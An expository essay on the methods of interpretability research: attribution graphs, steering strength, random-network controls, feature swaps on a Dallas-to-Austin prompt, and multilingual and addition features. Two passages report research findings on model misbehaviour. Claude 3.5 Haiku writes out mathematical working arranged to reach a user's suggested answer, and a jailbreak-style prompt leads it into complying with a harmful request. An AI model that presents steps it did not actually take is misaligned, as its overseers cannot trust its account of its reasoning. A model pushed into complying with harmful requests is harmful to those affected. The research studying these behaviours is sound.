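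The strength of an intervention can decide whether it appears to work. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "antonym" features with "synonym" features on prompts in three languages, they used six times the features' activation on an ordinary synonym prompt, which they call an unnatural strength. The output switched from antonyms to synonyms at about four times that activation, so an experiment at twice the activation would have shown no switch. The intervention layer matters too. Their technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

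Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested how much these decisions matter by repeating a rhyme-steering experiment from the original work on four small open models. The original paper gave no numerical steering strength for it. Jacopin tried eight strengths on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and the best value ranged from 1 to 25. The choice of feature to inject mattered even more. In one combination, changing a single feature increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the injected word's original probability. Even then, the word's probability was only 0.009, so how dramatic the result seems also depends on whether the researcher reports the ratio or the probability.

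The counting rule can even reverse a result. In another experiment, Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break and counted how many of 720 sampled lines ended in a word that rhymed with it. The injection raised the count from 21 to 38, which seems to support planning, but the count included lines in which the model wrote "around" straight away and then repeated it at the end. Without the lines that ended in "around" itself, the count rose only from 17 to 23. Under stricter rules it fell, from 20 to 4 by one count and from 20 to 0 by another.

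Five decisions with three defensible options each allow 243 different analyses of the same prompt. A researcher who stops adjusting when the graph makes sense will tend to stop at the expected story, even when acting honestly.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists faced a related problem with brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. It tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 regions contain no signal, a test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 50 of them.

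Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that methods for explaining neural networks have the same weakness. They use "dead salmon" for cases in which a method gives an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Their evidence includes earlier findings that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights. Transcoders are closely related to sparse autoencoders, so a transcoder feature with a sensible label is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

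In their own experiments, Méloux and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. One probe used the activity of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative, and it did far better than random guessing on every layer. They then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. On every layer, the results for the trained model were statistically indistinguishable from those for the copies.

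For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. Much of this information is already in the tokens and survives random processing, so a probe can recover it even if the model has computed nothing. But not every finding fails this control. In another language model, the final layers represented the locations of places better than random layers did, although the tokens alone already carried much of that information.

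The comparison with random networks gives a simple test. The researcher scores an explanation on the trained network and then runs the same analysis on B randomised networks. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised networks scores as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. Which weights to randomise depends on the question. Randomising all the weights tests whether the finding needs any learning, while resetting one block of layers tests whether it depends on what that block has learned. Méloux and colleagues note that several such controls take no more computation than a single run of the model, so researchers can apply them to large models.

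Randomised networks do not help when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and Méloux and colleagues consider it the deeper problem. Their minimal example is a system that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Suppose a researcher tests each explanation by switching off everything outside it. A alone then reproduces the system's output on every input, and so does B alone. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple. Forcing one part to 1 while the input is 0 does separate them:

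| | Output for input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation with A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Planning and improvisation could be related in the same way on the "stone" couplet. In a real model, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the routes, because the routes can change with the context.

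The paper does not test attribution graphs, so it does not show that they produce dead salmon. An intervention that changes the output as a graph predicts is also better evidence than a probe, because it acts on the model's computation. But altering many other features might also have produced the same change, so the choice of control matters for interventions too.

### The case for exploration

One defence of the case studies is that they are exploratory. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses and compare the method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They expect finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, since researchers can test a known hypothesis with simpler tools. Méloux and colleagues accept this distinction and say their statistical framework is not meant for work that aims to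 generate hypotheses.

In the rhyme study, Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, but the graph instead pointed to features on the line break. They would have been unlikely to get this result by searching only for prompts that confirmed their expectation. However, they chose their case studies partly for interest, and surprising results are more interesting. The result is therefore evidence against confirmation bias, but not against selection in general.

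The defence also applies only to exploratory claims. In the introduction to the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues say that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". "Routinely" describes a frequency, which selected cases can suggest but not establish. Testing it requires a new set of prompts, chosen before anyone has seen their graphs.

### Remedies in use

The most direct remedy is to fix the list of prompts before tracing and report the results for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this in one rhyme experiment, where they injected planned words into a random sample of 25 poems. Their one-quarter success rate is also useful, although they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. If researchers reported how many prompts they tried, how many graphs they could read and how many mechanisms they found for each behaviour class, readers could work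 out limits like the 20% and 95% above.

Jacopin's reanalysis of earlier rhyme experiments covered 444 pairs of a prompt and an alternative rhyme. In 247 of them, steering had an effect that Jacopin's rule counted as detectable, and in all 247 it worked best at the last token of the prompt. The reanalysis reports the other 197 pairs as having no detectable effect, so readers can see that the finding doesn't describe all 444.

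Jacopin also registered the criteria for several experiments before running them, which made later changes visible. The registered rule counted 38 lines ending in a rhyme for "around". Jacopin labelled the stricter recounts as exploratory and published all six versions. For the random controls, the registered criterion was that no random feature should increase the target word's probability more than tenfold, and only one of three combinations passed. Jacopin reported the failure and then argued for judging the controls by the word's absolute probability, which stayed below 0.00007 in all 60 random trials, compared with 0.48, 0.85 and 0.009 for the chosen features. That argument is reasonable, but readers can give it less weight because it came after the result.

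In the same controls, random features also had their largest effect at the last token in most trials, so the location of the effect is weak evidence of where the model selects a rhyme. The size of the effect did distinguish the chosen features from random ones in two of the three combinations. In the third, the best random feature raised the probability of a word of its own to within a factor of four of the chosen feature's result, and Jacopin did not count that combination as evidence. The effect almost disappeared when Jacopin ran the procedure on copies of one model with random or shuffled weights.

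Jacopin tested four prompts, found the same result on all four, and reports the exact confidence interval, 0.40 to 1. But the prompts came from an earlier study that had already checked them, not from a random draw, so the interval has the same weakness as one calculated for hand-picked cases. Small base models rarely rhyme without carefully prepared prompts, so there are few to choose from.

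## Perturbing the traced prompt and its variants

Factual questions make a simpler test of interventions than rhymes, because the intermediate step has a known right answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", although the prompt never mentions Texas. Researchers call this two-hop recall, because the answer depends on a fact that the question leaves out. If the model reaches Austin by first identifying Texas, replacing its representation of Texas with that of another state should change the answer to that state's capital.

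### Two paths to Austin

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for this prompt, features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate a group of Texas features. Each of these responds to some context related to the state, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers group them as the concept of Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Both groups promote "Austin", directly and through a further group, "say Austin".

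Alongside this two-step path, a direct path runs from the Dallas features to "say Austin". It may reflect memorisation, since a model that has read many sentences mentioning both cities could link them without using the state. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut on this prompt.

How much each path contributes to the answer matters for a general claim. The model might answer questions about famous cities mostly through the shortcut and need the intermediate step only for obscure ones. The simplified diagram would look much the same in both cases, because it shows that both paths exist but not how much each contributes.

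### Inhibiting one group at a time

To check the graph against the original model, Lindsey and colleagues set the features in one group at a time to minus twice their original values. Without intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas and "say Austin" groups fell to 0% of their normal activity, while the other groups stayed at 88% or more. The most likely answers became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%), so the model still named a state capital but had lost the information about which state.

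By contrast, inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" groups but barely changed the Texas group. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with words that are not capitals. These results fit a graph in which one path supplies the state and another supplies the kind of answer.

The paper charts five such experiments. In four, the probability of "Austin" fell to 6% or less, but in the fifth it stayed at 91%. The fifth serves as a control because it shows that setting a group to minus twice its value doesn't always change the answer.

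Inhibiting the Dallas group cannot distinguish the two-step path from the shortcut, because both start there. A better test is to change the Texas group and leave the Dallas features unchanged.

### Swapping Texas for other places

For this test, Lindsey and colleagues needed features for another state, so they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They found an analogous graph, which runs from Oakland through California to Sacramento. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas group and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with four other places, each time taking the features from a prompt about a city there. In every case they set the Texas group to minus twice its value.

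| City in the source prompt | Features injected | Injection strength | Answer to the Dallas prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The Dallas features were still active during these swaps, so the shortcut was still pushing towards "Austin", but the changed Texas group overrode it. The swaps also show that features found on one prompt can take over a role on another, which is evidence that the two prompts share a mechanism for the second step.

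The California features might promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. The inhibition results make this unlikely, at least for Texas, because the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers inhibited "say a capital". A more direct check would ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and inject the same California features. If the features represent the state, the answer should be "Los Angeles".

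The three places outside the United States needed four times the injection strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may "fit" less naturally into the mechanisms active on the original prompt. If so, the mechanism has a range in Woodward's sense, working easily for US states and less easily for provinces, countries and empires.

There are at least two other possible explanations. The Dallas prompt contains the word "state", so features for that word still work against an answer about a province or an empire. The groups of features may also differ in strength. Ameisen and colleagues found such a difference in the acronym example on their 18-layer model, where the "say _A" group contained one feature and the "say D_" group contained six. Setting "say _A" to minus its normal value had only a minor effect on the output, but setting it to minus five times that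 value had a clear effect. A group with fewer or weaker features will need a stronger intervention, however well it fits.

Injecting the British Columbia features into a prompt about the province containing Toronto would help separate these explanations. If 2× were enough there, the difficulty on the Dallas prompt would come from the mismatch with "state", not from the mechanism.

### Forty-nine states

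Five swaps is a small sample, and the researchers chose the places themselves. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) ran a larger version on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with one prompt for each of the 49 states other than Texas. On each prompt, the experiment ablated that state's features, amplified Texas features from the Dallas graph and checked whether the answer changed to "Austin".

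| Texas features amplified | Answers changed to "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Grouped by the paper's automatic method | 40 of 49 |
| Grouped by a person | 38 of 49 |
| Most influential in the Dallas graph, about 100 per swap | 6 of 49 |
| Random | 0 of 49 |

The random control rules out the possibility that any perturbation would have redirected the answer. The most influential features scored low, so high influence in the graph was not enough for a set of features to carry the idea of Texas to another prompt, whereas grouping features by their role was.

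The set covers every other state, so nobody can have picked only the states that worked. This makes 40 successes out of 49 a much better basis for a general claim than five out of five. However, all 49 swaps amplify Texas features and aim at the same answer, so they test how widely one set of features works. Features for Vermont or Idaho might not transfer as well. The result is also for Gemma 2, so it does not add to the count for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

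### Constrained patching

How much an intervention confirms depends on how researchers carry it out. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues avoid adding or subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs, because this can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of layer 3's output may be a response to layer 2, so a change at layer 2 already alters layer 3. Adding the feature's contribution at layer 3 as well would then make the total effect too large.

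They use constrained patching instead:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose an intervention layer and a new activation for the feature.
3. At each layer up to the intervention layer, add the resulting change in the feature's contribution to the recorded MLP output, and hold the output at that value.
4. Run the remaining layers as usual, but with the recorded attention patterns.

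Up to the intervention layer, the MLP layers cannot react to the change. After it, they can. This difference determines which results are informative.

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → "Austin", with A at layer 1, B at layer 3 and C at layer 8. If the researcher inhibits A with the intervention layer at 3, B's input will fall by the amount that the edge from A to B predicts. With the MLP outputs and attention patterns fixed, that input is a linear function of what A writes, and the researcher calculated the edge from the same function. The prediction would therefore hold even if the rest of the graph were wrong.

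The effects on C and on the output, by contrast, depend on how the original model's layers respond after layer 3, so they can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Mechanisms missing from the graph can overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the original model.

On the Dallas prompt, the drop in the Texas group's activation after inhibiting Dallas may therefore be partly automatic, depending on which layers the features are in. The change in the answer from "Austin" to "Albany" or "Sacramento" is much better evidence.

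If the intervention layer is early, A's contributions to later layers keep their original values and the experiment tests only part of what A does, but if it is late, the fixed MLP outputs block the chain that the researcher wants to test. In the acronym example, the features "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" are in layer 13 and beyond, so inhibiting "Analytics" should have less and less effect as the intervention layer moves past 13 and those features can no longer respond.

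Ameisen and colleagues typically try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for finding out whether a path exists, but it means the reported effect is the largest available, not a typical one. They also describe an alternative, iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range so that they can react. This captures more of a feature's effects, but errors build up because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

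Fixing the attention patterns adds another limit, because a real change in the model's activity would also change where the heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues found that this reversed the result for a prompt that tricks Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to answer a harmful request, after which the model refuses at the start of a new sentence. When they set the "new sentence" features to zero and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly still refused, in different words. When they let the attention patterns change, so that the model could respond fully to the intervention, it kept complying.

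### Measured faithfulness

The swaps and inhibitions test particular paths. Ameisen and colleagues also measured mechanistic faithfulness across many features at once.

In one check, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, recorded how much each downstream feature changed, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.72. They do not name the model beside this figure. The graph evaluations around it mostly concern the 18-layer model, so it probably comes from there and can't be taken as a measurement of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

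A correlation of 0.72 means the graph is a good but imperfect guide to which features influence which others. However, the calculation uses absolute values, so a pair still counts as agreeing when the graph predicts excitation and the experiment finds inhibition. The interventions also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the effects on nearby features may be automatic.

On a sample of 20 prompts, the researchers also tested how well three measures of a feature's importance predict how far ablating it shifts the model's output. The feature's influence in the graph was the best predictor, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. This supports using the whole graph, including indirect paths, over the two simpler measures.

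A more demanding check directly compares the local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both and measured how similar the resulting changes in activity were at each later layer. They tried three kinds of change: strengthening or weakening an earlier feature, pushing the activity in the direction a feature is most sensitive to, and pushing it in a random direction.

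One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. At that angle, even a prediction of the ideal size would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the disagreement at this point is in the direction of the change rather than its size. For the 18-layer model and its largest transcoder, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer.

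The errors compound over further layers, so the direction of the predicted change gradually becomes less accurate and its size can become completely wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and worse on size, although they reconstruct the model's activity more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from the frozen normalisation denominators, which in the original model would rescale the activity after each change. Transcoders that write to one layer at a time had broadly similar results.

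These measurements seem to conflict with the successful interventions in the case studies, partly because the case studies use much easier tests. They change whole groups of features and check only whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction, at the layer where the effect is largest.

An arithmetic example shows how much detail this can miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95", using separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers inhibited the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered "98". This fits the explanation that the model adds the remaining 9 to itself, which gives a number ending in 8. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 9 should give "92", but the model answered "91". Both experiments supported the separation between the two paths, but only the first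 fit the detailed explanation of the last digit.

A path with several steps passes through many layers, so general measurements are weak evidence that it exists in the original model, and each such path needs to be tested with its own intervention.

### Steering strength

In the Dallas experiments, the researchers set the Texas features to minus twice their normal values, which cannot happen in ordinary use because feature activations are never negative. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting features to zero is often not enough to change the model's output, and that injected features often need to be much stronger than usual. They choose the strengths by trial and error and call the choice somewhat ad hoc.

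Their explanation is that an intervention captures only part of a mechanism. If the transcoder misses part of the model's representation of Texas, for example, setting the Texas features to zero will leave that part in place. But a strong intervention might also be necessary because the model has another way of reaching the answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Texas features contribute 3 to the score for "Austin", the direct path from Dallas contributes 1 and other features contribute 1. The best rival answer has a fixed score of 1.

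| Texas features set to | Texas path | Direct path | Other features | Score for "Austin" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Austin |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Austin |
| Minus the normal value | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | rival |
| Minus twice the normal value | −6 | 1 | 1 | −4 | rival |

With the Texas features set to zero, the model in this example still answers "Austin" through the other paths. The strongest setting changes the answer because it removes the Texas step and also adds a push against "Austin" that cancels the shortcut. A researcher who tried only that setting might wrongly conclude that the model needs the Texas step.

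The same problem affects injections. Injecting the British Columbia features at 8× may show what the model can be forced to do rather than what it does when it answers questions about Canada. The local replacement model also predicts the size of distant effects too poorly for researchers to work out from the graph how strong an injection should need to be and compare that with the strength they used.

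Reporting the answer at every strength from zero upwards and applying the same strengths to random features would make such results easier to interpret. Neither step would confirm the mechanism, because an intervention can have the expected effect on the output without the expected mechanism being present. When Jacopin steered rhymes in open models, the results had the same shape as in the original paper, but none of the probes found the planned-word features that the paper describes on the line break.

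### Changing the question

Editing the prompt avoids the problem of choosing how strongly to intervene, because the model processes an ordinary input and every feature takes whatever value the text produces. Lindsey and colleagues edited prompts to test their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles hints in mathematics problems.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares two kinds of problem, both with a suggested answer from the user. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, which it can do, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. In the other, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote out its working and gave 0.8 as the cosine. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, so the written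 steps were arranged to arrive at that answer. The paper calls this motivated reasoning.

Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. The researchers then varied the suggested answer in both problems. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer. In the square root problem, the model always got 8 for the square root of 64 and finished with the correct answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself first.

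The graphs lead to predictions about new prompts. If the model works backwards from the hint, changing the hint should change the working, and if it calculates the answer, the hint should make no difference. Both predictions were correct. The account also makes more specific predictions that could fail. A hint of 3 should produce a cosine of 0.6. A hint of 7 would require a cosine of 1.4, which is impossible, so the model would have to either ignore the hint or get the mathematics wrong. Testing such cases would show where the mechanism stops working.

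Prompt variants test behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. A model that ignored the hint until the last line and then copied it would also finish at the suggested answer. The varied hints rule out the claim that the model calculates the cosine independently, but supporting the claim that it works backwards requires the intermediate value and the interventions. The variants show that the behaviour extends beyond the traced prompt, while the interventions connect the behaviour on that prompt to particular features.

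Even together, the graphs cover only two problems. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial and had a clear idea of what they expected to find. The graphs also don't show why the model relied on the hint in one case and not the other. A natural hypothesis is that it relies on hints when it cannot calculate the answer, but the two problems differ in other ways, including the operation and the wording. Testing the hypothesis would take many problems of varying difficulty, with hints that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

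### From perturbations to general claims

The Dallas experiments strongly support the claim that, on at least one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a representation of Texas to work out its answer, and that changing this representation changes the answer in the expected way. They also support the broader claim that the second step, going from a state to its capital, does not depend on the word "Dallas", because the model can do it when the state's features come from another prompt.

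The swaps provide much less evidence about the first step, because the researchers insert the new state by hand. The model never has to work out that Oakland is in California. Only the graphs for the source prompts and the Dallas inhibition provide evidence about that step. A model that answered most questions by shortcut and rarely activated the state's features by itself could still pass every swap test.

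For the same reason, a high success rate in swapping doesn't show how often the model relies on an intermediate state without intervention. The 40 successes out of 49 in Gemma 2 show only how often Texas features can redirect an answer. Measuring that reliance requires tracing a set of two-hop questions and checking each for the intermediate step.

The direct path shows that two-step reasoning isn't the only mechanism on this prompt. To find out whether the model needs the Texas step, researchers would have to set the Texas features to zero, not to a negative value, and show that the answer changes. If the answer stayed the same, they would still have to work out whether the direct path or an unexplained remainder of the Texas representation had preserved "Austin". Cutting the direct path as well would help, since "Austin" could then survive only through parts of the computation that the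 graph doesn't explain.

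## Features and connections that recur across prompts

In the Dallas swaps, researchers moved features from one prompt to another by hand. They can also trace several prompts without intervening and check whether the same features are active on each. If a feature carries out the same step on two differently worded prompts, the mechanism can't be an accident of the first prompt. To show this, the feature has to influence the answer in the same way on both prompts, not just be active on both.

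### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have similar structures. Features for smallness and for antonyms, which are active on text in many languages, lead to features for largeness. Features for an opening quotation mark in a particular language track the language of the text and help produce the word for "large" in that language.

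The groups the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence.

The count of 20 is evidence that the model represents the three questions in largely the same terms. The count of 10 is more relevant to a claim about a mechanism, because it covers features that helped to produce the answer each time. But it is less stable, because a feature just above the pruning threshold in English may be just below it in French, and a looser threshold would raise the count without any change in the model. Neither count is a share of the whole graph, since both leave out features the researchers had already classed as language-specific.

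Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part of the question separately:

| Part changed | Features inhibited | Features added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym features in the middle layers | synonym features from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | size features on the word for "small" | heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
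| Language | language features in the first few layers | those of another language | the opposite of "small" in the other language |

The first two swaps are more informative because features from English prompts worked in French and Chinese sentences. The synonym features also took effect at about the same strength in all three languages, which suggests that the later layers respond to them in much the same way whatever the language. In the Dallas experiments, by contrast, features for places outside the United States needed a much stronger injection than those for US states.

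However, the antonym features seem to turn small into large by changing where attention heads attend, and the graphs leave out this important step because they freeze attention. The swap shows that these features matter in all three languages, but not that the heads do the same thing in each.

The last steps also differ by language. The multilingual features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones. The English quotation-mark features work mainly by suppressing features that suppress "large" in English, which makes English the default output. So the claim that the model uses one mechanism for all three languages is more accurate for the middle of the computation than for the end.

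*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether models share features across languages only because English dominates their training data. It compared models trained with different proportions of English and found that shared representations formed even when no language dominated.

### Overlap on translated paragraphs

One antonym is a narrow basis for a claim about multilingual features, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured feature overlap on paragraphs on many topics, which Claude had translated into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. For example, if 300 features were active on the English version, 250 on the French and 150 on both, the overlap would be 150 / 400, or 0.375. For comparison, they computed this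 ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were shared more across languages. Overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for the pairs that don't share an alphabet (English and Chinese, French and Chinese). This is much broader evidence than the antonym prompts provide, but it concerns only which features are active and, like the count of 20, doesn't show what they do.

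The ratio also depends on the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), reported that overlap rises as samples get longer. One possible cause is activity unrelated to meaning, such as features for position in the text, which would appear in any pair of long samples. Alternatively, the model may build a fuller representation as it processes more text, and this may depend less on the language.

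To separate the two explanations, the update compares the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. On average, sentences do not get longer through a paragraph, so unrelated activity should affect both about equally. Overlap between translations was higher for the last sentences. Overlap between unrelated paragraphs was higher for the first sentences, which also fits the second explanation, since a fuller representation should separate texts with different meanings. These results, which the update presents as preliminary, support the second explanation but do not show how much of the rise in overlap with length it accounts for. Overlap figures are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length.

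### Ten thousand sums

Two-digit addition is a rare behaviour class in which researchers can test every prompt, whereas they can only sample translated paragraphs. Starting from "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two paths. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This is a lookup table feature, meaning that it links a particular pair of inputs to a property of their sum, and it feeds features for sums ending in 5. On the other path, features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for a sum near 92. Together the two paths support the answer 95.

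To see how an addition feature behaves on other sums, the researchers drew an operand plot, a 100 by 100 grid showing the feature's activity at the "=" sign for every pair of operands a and b. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends only on a or only on b appears as stripes. Features for last digits form a regular grid of points. A "6 + 9" feature that fits its label exactly is active on 200 of the 10,000 prompts, 100 in which a ends in 6 and b in 9, and 100 in which a ends in 9 and b in 6. For this class of prompts, the plot shows every case in which the feature is active. For most other features, researchers have to rely on a sample of texts.

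There is also a structural reason to expect an intermediate step on every sum. Suppose a feature could read both numbers directly and be active exactly when the sum is 5. Apart from its threshold θ, its input would be a part g(a) that depends on the first number plus a part h(b) that depends on the second. To be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it would need

g(1) + h(4) > θ and g(2) + h(3) > θ

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

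[g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)] > 2θ

At least one bracket must then exceed θ, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. The model therefore needs a step between reading the numbers and representing their sum, and lookup table features provide one. The argument applies to every sum, including those nobody has traced, but it doesn't show that lookup table features always provide this step.

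Ameisen and colleagues also examined the part of each connection that is the same on every prompt, keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features for a number ending in 5 receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Together, the connections form a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59 that covers sums missing from the original. However, the researchers intervened on the traced sum, so the evidence that the model depends on these connections is weaker for other sums.

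### The same feature in tables and citations

Researchers at Anthropic also found the "6 + 9" feature active on text that contains no explicit sum. One example is a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier periods in the table lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one started at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. The feature is active where the model predicts that number.

Another example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so predicting it again means adding numbers that end in 9 and 6. Lindsey and colleagues traced this prediction and found five features they recognised from their arithmetic graphs, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

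They then replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The addition account predicts this change, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing "6 + 9" had only a weak direct effect on the output but still changed the prediction through the features for sums. The citation is therefore much better evidence of a general mechanism than the astronomical table, for which the paper reports only that the feature was active.

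The researchers found these cases by reading the texts on which the feature is active. This shows how varied its contexts are but not how much of the model's addition depends on it. Suppose a collection of texts contains 1,000 places where the model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and the feature is active at 100 of them. A search that starts from the feature will find those 100 and miss the other 900. To measure coverage, researchers would have to collect all 1,000 places first. It is also unclear how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

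Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also appears to reuse addition. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, the model finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Goodfire describes these numbers as positions on circles in the model's activity, not as transcoder features. The result supports the idea that models reuse arithmetic in other tasks, but it doesn't show that Llama uses the same steps as Claude.

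### Virtual weights and interference

Reading connections directly from the weights would avoid the need to collect prompts. Only the part of a virtual weight that runs directly along the residual stream is the same on every prompt, and from here on "virtual weight" refers to that part alone. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

V(s→t) = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers between s and t) · (t's encoder vector)

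A feature's decoder vector is the direction in which it writes to a layer's output, and the target's encoder vector is the direction in which it reads. Their dot product is large if they are aligned.

Some weights connect features that are never active together. This problem, called interference, arises because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their team turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. A graph for a single prompt includes only the features active on that prompt, so most meaningless connections drop out.

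Ameisen and colleagues checked how common unused connections are. They took 1,000 features from the graphs of their addition prompts in the 18-layer model and looked for pairs that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together, though some of these pairs might be active together on other text. A large negative weight is harder to interpret, because it may be the reason the two features are never active together.

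Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured whether individual weights improve a model's predictions. In their one-layer model, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight made predictions worse whenever it affected them. But the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text, which go to outputs that begin Chinese characters, were very helpful.

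### Weighting connections by co-activity

One remedy is to restrict the analysis to a narrow domain, as with addition. To apply the idea more widely, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a(t) × a(s)] / E[a(t)]

Here a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target features, and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active.

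Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is a "sum ends in 5" feature with a threshold of 3 and that the data consist of four tokens:

| Token | "6 + 9" (V = 0.6) | "7 + 8" (V = 0.6) | "in a sum" (V = 0.1) | "wine regions" (V = 1) | Input to target | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "=" after 36 + 59 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "=" after 27 + 48 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
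| a word in a wine guide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
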